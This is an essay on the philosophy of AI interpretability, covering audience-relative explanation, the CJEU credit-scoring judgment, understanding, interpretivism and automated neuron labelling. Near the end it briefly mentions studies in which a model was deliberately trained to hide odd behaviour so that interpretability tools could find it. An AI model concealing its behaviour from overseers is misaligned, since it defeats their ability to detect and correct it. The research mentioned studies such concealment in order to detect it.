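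Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, base a formal theory of causal explanation on a theory of conversation. They report that their theory of explanation implies several features that philosophers already regarded as marks of a good explanation. This gives the audience view some independent support, because a theory that left out the listener would need a separate justification for those features.

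If explanations are tailored to their audience, a bank could tell the applicant one story and the regulator another. *Explanation for Whom?*, on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, begins with a developer and a regulator who read the same feature-attribution plot carefully and disagree about whether it explains anything. The paper proposes a single "hospitable" record instead of a separate document for each of them. The record gives a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions about a case, bases all the answers on the same decision, and shows where they diverge. For the refusal in our example, it would list the applicant's debts and the raised threshold side by side. Someone would still have to decide which questions are legitimate, and a bank might leave out the one about the threshold.

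### A definition with the interpreter written in

The most explicit version of the view comes from Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to minimise its error. Barbiero and colleagues add the condition that the model be interpretable for *h*, a "target entity", which may be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI system. They then use assumptions about *h* to derive what this condition requires.

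They develop the theory for what they call a bounded formal user, who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of giving each concept a value for a particular object, and limited computing power. In their example, the vocabulary consists of "small", "round" and "and". The user judges that an object is round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and multiplies the two to get 0.27 for "small and round". Another user might take the lower of the two values and get 0.3, so two users with the same vocabulary can still be different interpreters.

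A model is interpretable for a bounded formal user if it meets three premises.

- Concept alignment: the model and the user agree on the meaning of every concept. If the user thinks that an object is round, so must the model.
- Concept-prediction dependency: fixing the values of the shared concepts fixes the output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, a new background must not change its answer.
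- Hypothesis space alignment: the model combines concepts only in ways that the user can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and" is perfectly well formed, but no person can reason with it.

Barbiero and colleagues turn each premise into a symmetry, a statement about what must stay the same when something else changes. The first symmetry is about meaning. A "size" of 1.3 could be in any unit, so we learn very little from a single score. We can see what the user means by "size" from how her score changes when the object changes.

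Let u(z) be the user's score for a concept on an object z, and m(z) the model's score. The model preserves the user's meaning if every change g that raises the user's score for all objects, so that u(g(z)) > u(z) for all z, also raises the model's, so that m(g(z)) > m(z) for all z. The two scores can rise by different amounts. If enlarging an apple raises the user's score for "size" but lowers the model's, the model has not preserved the user's meaning. Researchers seldom have the changes themselves, so they check whether the model ranks pairs of objects in the same order as the user.

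We can see what *h* does in this definition by keeping a model fixed and varying the user. Imagine a model that scores objects in photographs for "small" and "round" and multiplies the scores. Its score for "small" depends on how little of the picture the object fills. For one photograph it gives 0.3 and 0.9, so it outputs 0.27, and two users who look at the photograph give the same numbers as the model. Now someone replaces the object with a copy half the size and photographs it from a quarter of the distance, so that it looks twice as wide. The model's score for "small" drops to, say, 0.1. The first user, who means "small in the picture", lowers her score as well. The second means "physically small" and raises his to 0.6. The model's score has therefore moved in the right direction for the first user but the wrong direction for the second.

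| User | Is the model interpretable for this user? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means "small in the picture", knows "round", can multiply | Yes | All three premises hold |
| Means "physically small" | No | The model's score can fall when the user's rises |
| Has no concept of roundness | No | Squashing the object can change the output while "small" stays the same |
| Can only work with weighted sums | No | Multiplying two scores is not a weighted sum |

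Weighted sums show how the last premise becomes a test. If a function is a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, its value at any point is the average of its values at equal distances on either side. Our model gives 0.27 for the scores 0.3 and 0.9. Raising both by 0.1 gives 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40, and lowering both by 0.1 gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The average is 0.28, not 0.27, so we can show by calculation that the model fails the test, without relying on anyone's impression of it.

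Concept alignment is the hardest premise to guarantee. Barbiero and colleagues compared dozens of methods and found that many build one or both of the other premises into a model's architecture, but none builds in alignment. Some methods assume that the inputs already match human concepts, which is plausible for a table of incomes and debts but false for pixels. Others penalise misalignment during training or attach meanings after training. People who label a sparse autoencoder's entries may have to start again with each new version of the model.

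Barbiero and colleagues also trained language models according to these principles, and report that the models perform as well as comparable opaque ones. They checked alignment by testing whether the models' concepts predicted human annotations on new data, so in practice *h* was whoever wrote the annotations. The test gives no assurance that the models are interpretable for someone who uses the same words differently from the annotators.

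### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what makes an explanation intelligible to the person who receives it. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", and the information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

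A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the value the company gave to each factor, and the mathematical formula behind her score. The expert also included a list of scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check her result.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The complexity of the procedure does not excuse the company from explaining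 it. For a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

This is close to a legal version of the audience view. The interpreter is the person the decision affects, and the purpose is to let her state her case and contest the decision. The expert had a different purpose, checking the company's figures, and a formula is exactly what one needs for that. The Court held that disclosing the formula, though not forbidden, does not by itself explain the decision *to her*. Erasmus and colleagues, by contrast, would count even a correct but unreadable deduction as an explanation.

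The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, so the company could not satisfy them with a simple but inaccurate account that CK found clear. If the real assessment differed from the one described to her, the company must explain the difference. If it claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the court or the supervisory authority, which may understand it even if CK would not. The court or authority then decides how much CK may see.

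The judgment doesn't settle how much competence a company may expect of its readers. The regulation requires clear and plain language, "in particular" when the information is for a child, so the standard depends on the reader. But the Court gave no test for whether a particular person has understood.

### Satisfied but wrong

The main objection to the audience view is that it lets anything count as an explanation if somebody finds it satisfying. An applicant who believes in astrology might be satisfied to hear that the bank refused her because she is a Gemini. The scheme in *Behavior-Driven Explainability* seems to count this as an explanation if we apply it mechanically, because given her model of how banks work, adding "I am a Gemini" to her beliefs justifies the refusal for her.

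Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no real limits on the relevance relation, so someone could choose a relation on which almost any truth explains almost any other. Their example was an astrological explanation of the date of John F. Kennedy's death. Räz calls this danger "radical subject-dependence" and lists it, along with untrue explanations, as a threat to objectivity. He thinks neither can be avoided entirely.

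The best reply is that the view makes interpretability depend on what an interpreter can do, and people are often wrong about that. We could give our astrologer the details of twenty other applicants and ask her which ones got a loan. She would presumably do no better than guessing if she used star signs, however sure she felt, but she would get all twenty right with the scoring rule and a calculator. In 2017, Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed a formal definition that, much like the error rates of Fürnkranz and colleagues, measures interpretability by how well a target, human or not, performs a specific task.

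Arbitrary relevance relations are also less of a problem for models than for Kennedy's death, because anyone with access to the bank's system can change the date of birth on the form and run it again to see whether the decision changes. The person who asks can choose which kind of factor interests her, but not which factors of that kind made a difference. This concedes something to people who think that explanations are facts about the model, since the audience view now relies on facts that hold for every audience. Most defenders of the audience view seem happy with that. Fleisher, for example, requires an explanation to have a good deal of accuracy, though not to be perfectly accurate.

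Barbiero and colleagues call interpretability "inherently subjective" and later write that it is "fully and objectively determined". The two remarks are consistent if the first is about the premises, which vary with *h*, and the second is about what follows once the premises are fixed. They infer that researchers can check the formal properties without user studies and should keep user studies for the choices that depend on people. That is fair, but the first premise involves the user's own scores, which nobody can calculate from the model. Barbiero and colleagues have to estimate them from examples that people have scored. A verdict about a real audience is therefore objective in the way a medical diagnosis is, and it can be wrong if the data about the person are bad.

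A harder problem for the view is that anyone can choose a convenient *h*. Suppose *h* is an exact copy of the model, with the model's internal features as its vocabulary. The copy shares all the model's concepts, nothing outside its vocabulary affects the output, and it can carry out every combination the model uses, so every model is interpretable for its own copy. A vendor could also name its own engineering team as the audience and truthfully describe the product as interpretable.

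This does not refute the definition, because "interpretable for its own copy" is true, though useless. But it means that the usefulness of a claim of interpretability depends on the interpreter it names, and the people who make such claims have an interest in naming one that is easy to satisfy. CK did not have to rely on the company's choice, because the regulation had already made her the interpreter.

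## The view that explanation requires a subject who understands

A copy of the model is a convenient interpreter because it only has to repeat the model's own calculation. Some philosophers would deny that it is an interpreter, since it need not understand why the calculation comes out as it does. They think explanation requires a subject who can understand, so in a world without such subjects, a network would still have weights, activations and causes, and there might be detailed records of them, but there would be no explanations.

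Ordinary usage gives this view some support. People explain things *to* somebody, and if the listener is completely lost, we tend to say the speaker only tried to explain. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, quotes David Lewis's requirement that "the recipient understands and believes what he is told". Terence Tao and other Fields Medalists declared in September 2026 that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. But someone can value understanding above everything else and still think, like defenders of the ontic account, that a proof nobody can follow explains its theorem. Anyone who wants to show that understanding is part of what an explanation *is* first needs an account of understanding.

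### Understanding as a skill

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt thinks that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent and is based on a theory they know how to use, which he calls an intelligible theory. His test for intelligibility is quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation. A theory that fails this test may still be intelligible in another way.

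The small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers illustrate this. Someone who knows that a model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it can predict which inputs the model might get wrong. If the input is 63, 62, 62, 62, for example, the three 62s together get nearly as much attention as the 63. Someone who has only the weights can run the model on that input and get the same output, but has no reason to try it.

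De Regt developed the idea from a 1920s quarrel, as he recounts in Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025). Erwin Schrödinger complained in print that Werner Heisenberg's quantum theory was unintelligible, because it consisted of abstract mathematics and nobody could picture an atom with it. De Regt treats picturing as a tool that helps many physicists use a theory, though those with other skills may prefer other tools. Christiaan Huygens is a harder case because he could follow Newton's mathematics but still found gravity incomprehensible, as he could not accept that nature worked that way. De Regt calls this metaphysical unintelligibility and distinguishes it from the kind that depends on skill.

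The physicist Ernst Mach thought that people just get used to such theories. De Regt agrees that standards of intelligibility change, but he doesn't think familiarity is enough for understanding. Someone who has read the word "manifold" a hundred times but can't work with the concept doesn't understand it.

This is a plausible account of understanding, but it supports only part of the claim about explanation. De Regt argues that scientists need intelligible theories to construct correct explanations. It doesn't follow that an explanation stops being one when nobody is left who could use it. The reviewer notes that de Regt sometimes seems to use his criterion to decide whether something is an explanation at all, and this leads to odd results. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, and most philosophers deny that the shadow's length explains the height, but de Regt accepts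 that in some contexts it does. The reviewer also worries that a just-so story, made up to fit the facts, could meet all his conditions.

### Explanations that feel right

Trout objects to a different idea of understanding, the feeling that an explanation has "clicked". Charles Sanders Peirce compared it to turning a key in a lock. Trout replies that alchemists surely had this feeling too. Galen must have found it satisfying to diagnose melancholy as an excess of black bile, and Paracelsus was certain that his universal medicine cured leprosy.

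Trout blames the feeling of understanding on two well-documented psychological biases. People are more confident in their answers than their accuracy justifies, and once they know how something turned out, they think they would have expected it. The feeling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although it strongly affects which explanations people accept. Trout concludes that what makes an explanation good doesn't depend on anyone's psychology.

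*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is, drawing on experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues. In the best-known experiment, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, tried to write out how the devices work, and then lowered their ratings. A researcher who looks at twenty images that activate a feature in a sparse autoencoder and labels it "wheels" may well feel that they understand the feature better than they do.

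In *Discussion note* (2004), De Regt answered Trout by defending a pragmatic conception of understanding that he considers relevant to knowledge. He developed the reply in *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009), arguing that science can't achieve its aims without the skills that make theories usable. Carl Hempel had kept understanding out of the theory of explanation partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the prevailing idea of understanding in his day was so subjective. De Regt can agree with Hempel and Trout that the feeling of understanding is unreliable, because his own account relies on skills, which can be tested. Keil's experiments fit this reply fairly well, since people discovered they didn't understand zips when they tried to use their supposed understanding.

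Trout is right, however, that no amount of skill with an account makes it accurate. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, says that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility rather than truth. He thinks that eighteenth-century chemists understood some things about burning through the theory of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. This may be right about the history of chemistry, but it is a dangerous standard for engineers. Someone might think that the network for y = 3a + 2b triples a and doubles b, when it actually adds them first. Her account is easy to use and always gives the right output, so by de Regt's criteria she probably understands the network's outputs. But she would make bad predictions about what happens when a colleague changes an internal value.

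### Kurt, Karl and the Martians

Interpretivist philosophers of mind give the interpreter a larger role. They hold that to have a belief or a desire is, roughly, to behave in a way that an interpreter could make sense of by ascribing it. If the same holds for AI systems, an explanation that mentions a system's goals or beliefs depends on a possible interpreter for its truth as well as its clarity.

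Donald Davidson described the interpreter's task in 1973 and called it radical interpretation. The interpreter meets a speaker, Kurt, and has no dictionary. She can observe which sentences Kurt accepts and when, but she doesn't know what they mean or what he believes. If she knew his beliefs, she could work out his meanings, and vice versa. To get started, she follows Davidson's principle of charity and assumes that Kurt is mostly right by her own standards. Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby, so the sentence probably means that it is raining. Without charity, she could take it to mean that the sun is shining and conclude that Kurt is always wrong about the weather. Davidson later held that there is nothing more to a speaker's meanings and beliefs than what a fully informed interpreter could learn.

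Davidson's interpreter relies on behaviour. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter can look inside the person. Lewis imagined a man called Karl and an interpreter who knows all the facts about him as a physical system. She must "solve for the rest", namely his beliefs, desires and meanings.

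Daniel Dennett asked when such ascriptions are worth making. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by working out what it ought to believe and want, and then what it would be rational for it to do. People do this with chess programs because it is much easier than tracing the code. Dennett imagined Martians who can predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body as he orders shares. They know how his fingers will move, but unless they also take the intentional stance, they miss that countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order.

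Dennett concluded that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour, visible only from the intentional stance. Whether a prediction from that stance succeeds is an objective matter, so the patterns don't exist merely in the observer's mind. But whether an observer needs them for prediction depends on computing power, and the Martians have enough to predict every event without them. The Martians still miss the generalisation, which is a better reason than limited computing power to think that the intentional description explains something the physics leaves out.

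### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers applies this tradition to AI. Propositional interpretability aims to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would not know whether the system has it as a goal, believes it or is only supposing it.

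Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought logger, a program that takes the facts about an AI system's computation and lists the system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. Lewis called the interpretation of Karl unrealistic because nobody has full knowledge of a brain. Researchers do have nearly full knowledge of a network's computation, so Chalmers thinks they have an advantage.

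Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Chalmers decides what an internal state represents by the information it carries and how the system uses that information. He cites an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play Othello. A probe could detect from the activations whether a particular square held a black piece. When the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there, so it was using the information.

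Attempts to find beliefs about the real world have had less clear results. In another experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also recommended flying to Rome to see the tower. But when given a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not supply the name "Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome could presumably make the connection in both directions. Neither method shows how to recognise a goal.

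Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, since it represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. This makes his project useful to people who would never say that a thermostat believes anything.

Chalmers defines interpretability as explanation in terms a human can understand, but he does not hold the strong view about explanation. He accepts that a system can have several explanations, and that an algorithmic one will often predict its behaviour better. He argues against relying on the algorithm alone because limited humans would find it hard to follow, it would not give the system's reasons, and it might miss generalisations, as with the Martians. Only the first objection depends on who receives the explanation. If a complete theory could calculate the attitudes from the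 computation, no interpreter would be needed to make the entries in the log true.

### "Lucie is high risk"

Davidson models charity on one person interpreting another. The philosophers of language Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever doubt that this works for AI. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they favour theories on which meaning depends partly on a system's environment and history, but argue that the existing versions have "crippling anthropocentric biases". They try to remove the details specific to humans and keep the general idea.

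A credit program that prints "Lucie is high risk" may not mean by those words what a bank clerk would mean. Some philosophers would choose the interpretation that gives the program the most true beliefs, and others the one that gives it the most knowledge. But a credit program may not have beliefs or knowledge, so Cappelen and Dever choose the interpretation that gives the *interpreter* the most knowledge. For example, Lucie's label could mean either that she is likely to default or that she resembles people the bank has refused before. The second reading is favoured if clerks who read the labels the first way keep forming false opinions, while clerks who read them the second way learn something true.

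This view is less human-centred about the machine, because the program doesn't need a mind for its outputs to mean something. But it gives the interpreter an even larger role than charity did. If two groups of readers can learn different things from the same output, they might have to assign it different meanings, even if the program hasn't changed.

Cappelen and Dever's later *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) considers systems whose outputs have contents that human languages cannot express. One example is a program that redesigns its own way of making maps. It might start to use an unfamiliar geometry and mix spatial relations with temporal and political ones, until nobody could recognise the result as a map. Davidson's method could fail here because we can see that the system is sorting things but have no categories that match its own. The method might also not apply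 at all, if the system lacks the beliefs, desires or rational action that the method assumes.

They think some communication would still be possible. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so the two don't have the same content, but a listener who replaces one with the other will mostly get by. Similarly, people might find contents of their own that play roughly the same role as the machine's.

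Davidson doubted that we could make sense of a language that nobody could translate into ours. If he was right, an output that no human could ever interpret has no meaning. Cappelen and Dever think that this mistakes a limit on translation for a limit on meaning. Their example of the map-maker makes that plausible, although they call their discussion exploratory and stipulate that the strange maps represent something. A defender of the strong view could also accept that the maps do, as long as some other subject could read them.

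### Who counts as competent?

These philosophers all hold that the interpreter must be competent, so they would not accept just anyone's account of what a network means. However, it is difficult to say what competence involves.

One could define the correct interpretation of a network as the one a competent interpreter would give. If a competent interpreter is someone who would interpret the network correctly, this definition is circular, and astrologers could define the correct interpretation of the stars in the same way.

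We could instead describe competence without mentioning correctness, for example as having a doctorate in machine learning, ten years of experience and access to all the weights. An interpreter with all of these can still be wrong. She might study the network that adds a and b first, and conclude that it triples a, doubles b and adds the results. If a colleague runs the network with a = 2 and b = 5 and changes its internal sum from 7 to 8, the output rises from 16 to 18. Her account does not include this sum, so the experiment counts against it. She is wrong because of how the network responds, not because a more competent interpreter disagrees with her.

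Interpretivists might compare explanation with colour. On one popular theory, a thing is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. The theory is not circular, because opticians can describe normal eyesight without listing all the red things. It works because we would find it strange to say that everyone with normal eyesight was wrong about the colour of tomatoes. Explanation is different in this respect, since every expert could plausibly be wrong about a network.

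They might also idealise the interpreter, so that she has seen the result of every possible intervention and never reasons badly. If the evidence settles how the network works, she will get the right answer, but only because she follows the evidence. If it leaves several interpretations open, ideal interpreters may disagree. This didn't trouble Davidson, who compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, using different numbers for the same facts. In that case, the facts are whatever all the acceptable interpretations have in common, and the interpreter's verdict doesn't create them.

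A better solution is to define a competent interpreter as someone who can work out what an explanation implies about new inputs or interventions. We can test this ability with explanations, including false ones, whose implications we already know, so the definition does not depend on which account of the network is correct. The test shows whether an explanation is intelligible to the interpreter, but whether the explanation is faithful depends on the network.

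The dilemma is therefore a serious problem for the view that interpreters determine which explanations are true. It is a much weaker objection to the view that an account counts as an explanation only if some competent subject can use it, because facts about the network can still determine whether the account is true.

### A grasp that is not an interpretation

Explaining understanding as a competence may presuppose understanding. In *Know-how as Competence*, Löwenstein follows Gilbert Ryle in treating know-how as an ability to do something well, guided by an understanding of what that takes. If understanding a network is a skill of this kind, it seems to need a further understanding to guide it, which would need another, and so on.

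The same problem arises with the words of an explanation. A researcher who reads that a circuit "adds the two numbers" has to take "adds" in the right way. If she does this by interpreting the word, her interpretation is a further statement, such as "it combines them into a sum", and she has to interpret "sum" as well. Interpretivism makes the regress worse. On that view, her thoughts are about addition only if someone could interpret them that way, and this second interpreter's thoughts also need interpreting.

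Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), using the example of a teacher who asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. The teacher can't use the numbers up to 1,000 to prove him wrong, because they fit the pupil's rule as well as the teacher's, just as infinitely many formulas fit the same table. The teacher could give him a second rule for applying the first, but the pupil might misapply that one too.

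Wittgenstein answered that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*". People show this grasp in what they call following or breaking the rule in particular cases. They learn by example and correction, and eventually apply the rule without consulting anything. The researcher understands "adds" if she can apply it to new cases and notice mistakes, so nobody has to read a further explanation inside her head.

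This is enough to stop the regress, and it fits well with de Regt's idea that understanding shows itself in use. But people can have this kind of grasp only where there is a difference between applying a word correctly and incorrectly. Wittgenstein connected that difference with customs and training, though philosophers still argue about how much the community contributes. The custom for using "adds" is very stable, but there is hardly any custom for a label that three researchers invented last month for a pattern in one network. They may find at the first odd case that they have been using the label differently from one another.

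A stable practice does not make its claims true, since alchemists also had one. Wittgenstein's answer also did not show that whoever goes on correctly must be human. If a machine passes the same tests as the researcher, anyone who denies that it understands needs another argument. De Regt says in the Brain Inspired interview that he hesitates to call this real understanding, because he had always thought of science as something human beings do.

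### Readers with a history

Hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, offers a possible reason to reserve understanding for humans. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, draws on thinkers such as Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that readers always approach a text with expectations from their language and tradition, and that reading can change those expectations. Razeghi reserves "hermeneutic understanding" for people with such a history and describes a language model's outputs as candidate readings, which a person has to judge and adopt.

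Razeghi worries mainly that people will treat a fluent output as the settled meaning of a text. For example, a model's summary of a court case might leave out the dissenting opinions, and a reader could not tell from it that the judges had disagreed. Razeghi therefore wants systems to state their assumptions, offer competing readings and show which passages support them.

These are sensible proposals, but they don't depend on the claim that models can't understand. Razeghi presents the restriction to humans as a choice of terms and sets aside whether models understand. The best reason given for the choice is that an institution can hold a person accountable for a reading. But an official can be accountable for a decision she doesn't understand, and a child can understand a story without being accountable for anything. Razeghi is also concerned with how people read what models write, which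 is a different task from explaining why the models wrote it.

Morreale, Serrà and Mistufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, do discuss explanations of the models themselves. They reject the assumption that a model already contains meaning which researchers only have to uncover. They draw instead on Karen Barad, who generalised Niels Bohr's idea that what physicists observe in a quantum experiment depends partly on the apparatus. Morreale and colleagues argue that an interpretation emerges from a model, a tool, a person and a context together, and that the encounter changes the person, so she is a slightly different interpreter the next time. They suggest interfaces that present several explanations, even conflicting ones, and let people work with the differences.

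In a published analysis of a language model, researchers labelled a group of features "Michael Jordan", but some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Jordan. Morreale and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers impose their own categories on a model.

That criticism of the label is fair, but it is a problem for the claim that nothing about the model comes before the encounter. Bohr's apparatus affects what physicists observe, yet two physicists with the same apparatus get the same pattern whatever they believe about it. Similarly, someone who had never heard of Michael Jordan could test the same features on the same texts and find that some of the features responded more strongly to air conditioners.

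## The view that a machine can be the interpreter

A program could also test the "Michael Jordan" features. It could run them on thousands of sentences, detect the air conditioners, and predict which new sentences would activate the features. According to the functional view, a program that does this well has interpreted the features, because an interpreter is anything that can use an explanation to predict a model's behaviour, answer questions about it or change it in the intended way.

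The audience view already allows an AI system to be the interpreter, and de Regt thinks scientists show their understanding by using a theory. The functional view adds that successful use is enough for understanding. Its appeal is partly practical, since a large model has far more parts than people could examine one by one.

### Teacher and student

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018) gave an early formal statement of the view in *TIP*, having first proposed it in 2017. They were inspired by the theory of computation, which classifies formal languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. Similarly, they define interpretability relative to a "target model", which may be a person, a linear formula or a decision tree.

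Let e be the target's expected error on some task, and e′ its expected error after a procedure has given it some information. The procedure is δ-interpretable for that target if e′ ≤ δe, so a smaller δ means a more useful procedure. The target must remain the same kind of model throughout. For example, a linear formula's weights may change, but terms that multiply its inputs together may not be added, so it can't use information about how two inputs interact.

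Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a teacher and the target to a student. A parent can test the student before and after the lesson without having to understand the lesson. The researchers calculated δ for several published experiments, some with people and some with formulas.

| Target | What it received | Error before | Error after | δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear formula that predicts healthcare costs | 19 more variables about diagnoses | 103.64% | 95.83% | 0.925 |
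| Engineer at a semiconductor factory | A list of at most four rules about his process | 20% of wafers out of specification | 19% | 0.95 |
| Students who diagnose a disease from symptoms | Rules in a fixed order | 50% (guessing) | 18% | 0.36 |
| Students who diagnose a disease from symptoms | Separate if-then rules | 50% (guessing) | 3% | 0.06 |

If δ is above 1, the lesson made the student worse, and they call such a teacher "interpretable but bad".

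The 19 variables in the healthcare example came from a more complex model whose own error was 96.52%, so the linear formula ended up slightly more accurate than that model. The formula captured something useful about healthcare costs, but δ doesn't show whether it could predict the complex model's outputs. Making agreement with the complex model the task fixes this. In another of their examples, decision trees extracted from a complex model agreed with it 94% of the time, compared with 85% for ordinary trees, which gives δ = 0.06/0.15 = 0.4. With this task, δ measures an improvement in simulatability.

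Dhurandhar and colleagues also rely on human judgement when they allow a formula with 19 extra variables. The formula is arguably no longer the same kind of model, but they allow it because experts still find it easy to understand.

### The explainer and the simulator

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label neurons. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a page of class notes, describes the three models in the method. The *subject* is the model under study, here GPT-2. Researchers run it on some text and record how strongly one neuron responds to each word. The *explainer* reads the words with their activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. The *simulator* gets only this description and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word. The description's score is the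 correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The score therefore depends on the simulator as well as the description. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, discusses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its activation is 1 on the first "stop" in "Please don't stop singing when we reach the bus stop" and 0 on the other nine words.

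| Description | Simulator | Words on which it predicts 1 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Careful | The first "stop" | 1 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Ignores the condition | Both | 0.67 |
| "stop" | Careful | Both | 0.67 |

One score of 0.67 is due to the description and the other to the simulator, but nobody could tell which from the number alone. EleutherAI adds that this kind of scoring overrates descriptions that are too broad. In a text of a hundred words with nine cases of "don't stop" and one "bus stop", the description "stop" would score 0.94.

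GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary, which has the same title as the paper, just over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. More capable explainers did better on average, but even GPT-4 did worse than people.

The descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions and found high error rates even among the most confident ones, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied. An interpreter can thus be good at predicting when a neuron is active and still be unable to use that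 knowledge to change the model's behaviour.

Newer systems let the explainer run experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe an agent that writes twelve sentences that should activate a feature and twelve similar ones that should not, then revises its description if the feature doesn't respond as predicted. One feature was first labeled as being about knowledge and troubleshooting in technology, but after testing, the agent found that it responded mainly to informal French. A revised description performed best for about 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model behind the agent. These percentages are weak evidence that revision helps, because up to four revisions competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time.

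Good labels may also do little to help someone predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

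They then asked another AI system to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. They gave it the conversation and, in some trials, access to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, including a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never stated that one led to the other. The tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had deliberately trained a model to hide some odd behaviour, so the result may not hold for every use.

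### Text for a language model to read

People can read the descriptions that GPT-4 writes for neurons. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) dropped the requirement that people be able to read the output. They argue that AI agents now do much of data analysis, but with tools whose output suits human readers. They think researchers should design tools for the agents.

In their experiment, a coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) repeatedly rewrites a program that fits a model to a table of data and prints text describing the fitted model. After each attempt, the agent receives the models' accuracy on 65 datasets and the number of test questions GPT-4o answered correctly from the printed text alone. There are 200 tests in six groups.

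| Group | Tests | Typical question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attribution | 32 | Which input matters most? |
| Point simulation | 43 | What does the model predict for this input? |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | How does the prediction change if this input rises by 1? |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | Which input would give this output? |
| Structural understanding | 28 | Is the model compact? |
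| Complex function simulation | 37 | What does the model predict when inputs interact or there are thresholds? |

Singh and colleagues used a random 43 of these during development and held back the other 157.

One printed text gave the formula y = 2.98x<sub>0</sub> + 1.97x<sub>1</sub> + 0.03x<sub>2</sub> + 0.01. GPT-4o could calculate an output from it, but failed when asked which input would produce a given output. The formula contained the information needed to answer that question, but GPT-4o could not easily use it, much like the program that could evaluate 3a + 2b but not rearrange it.

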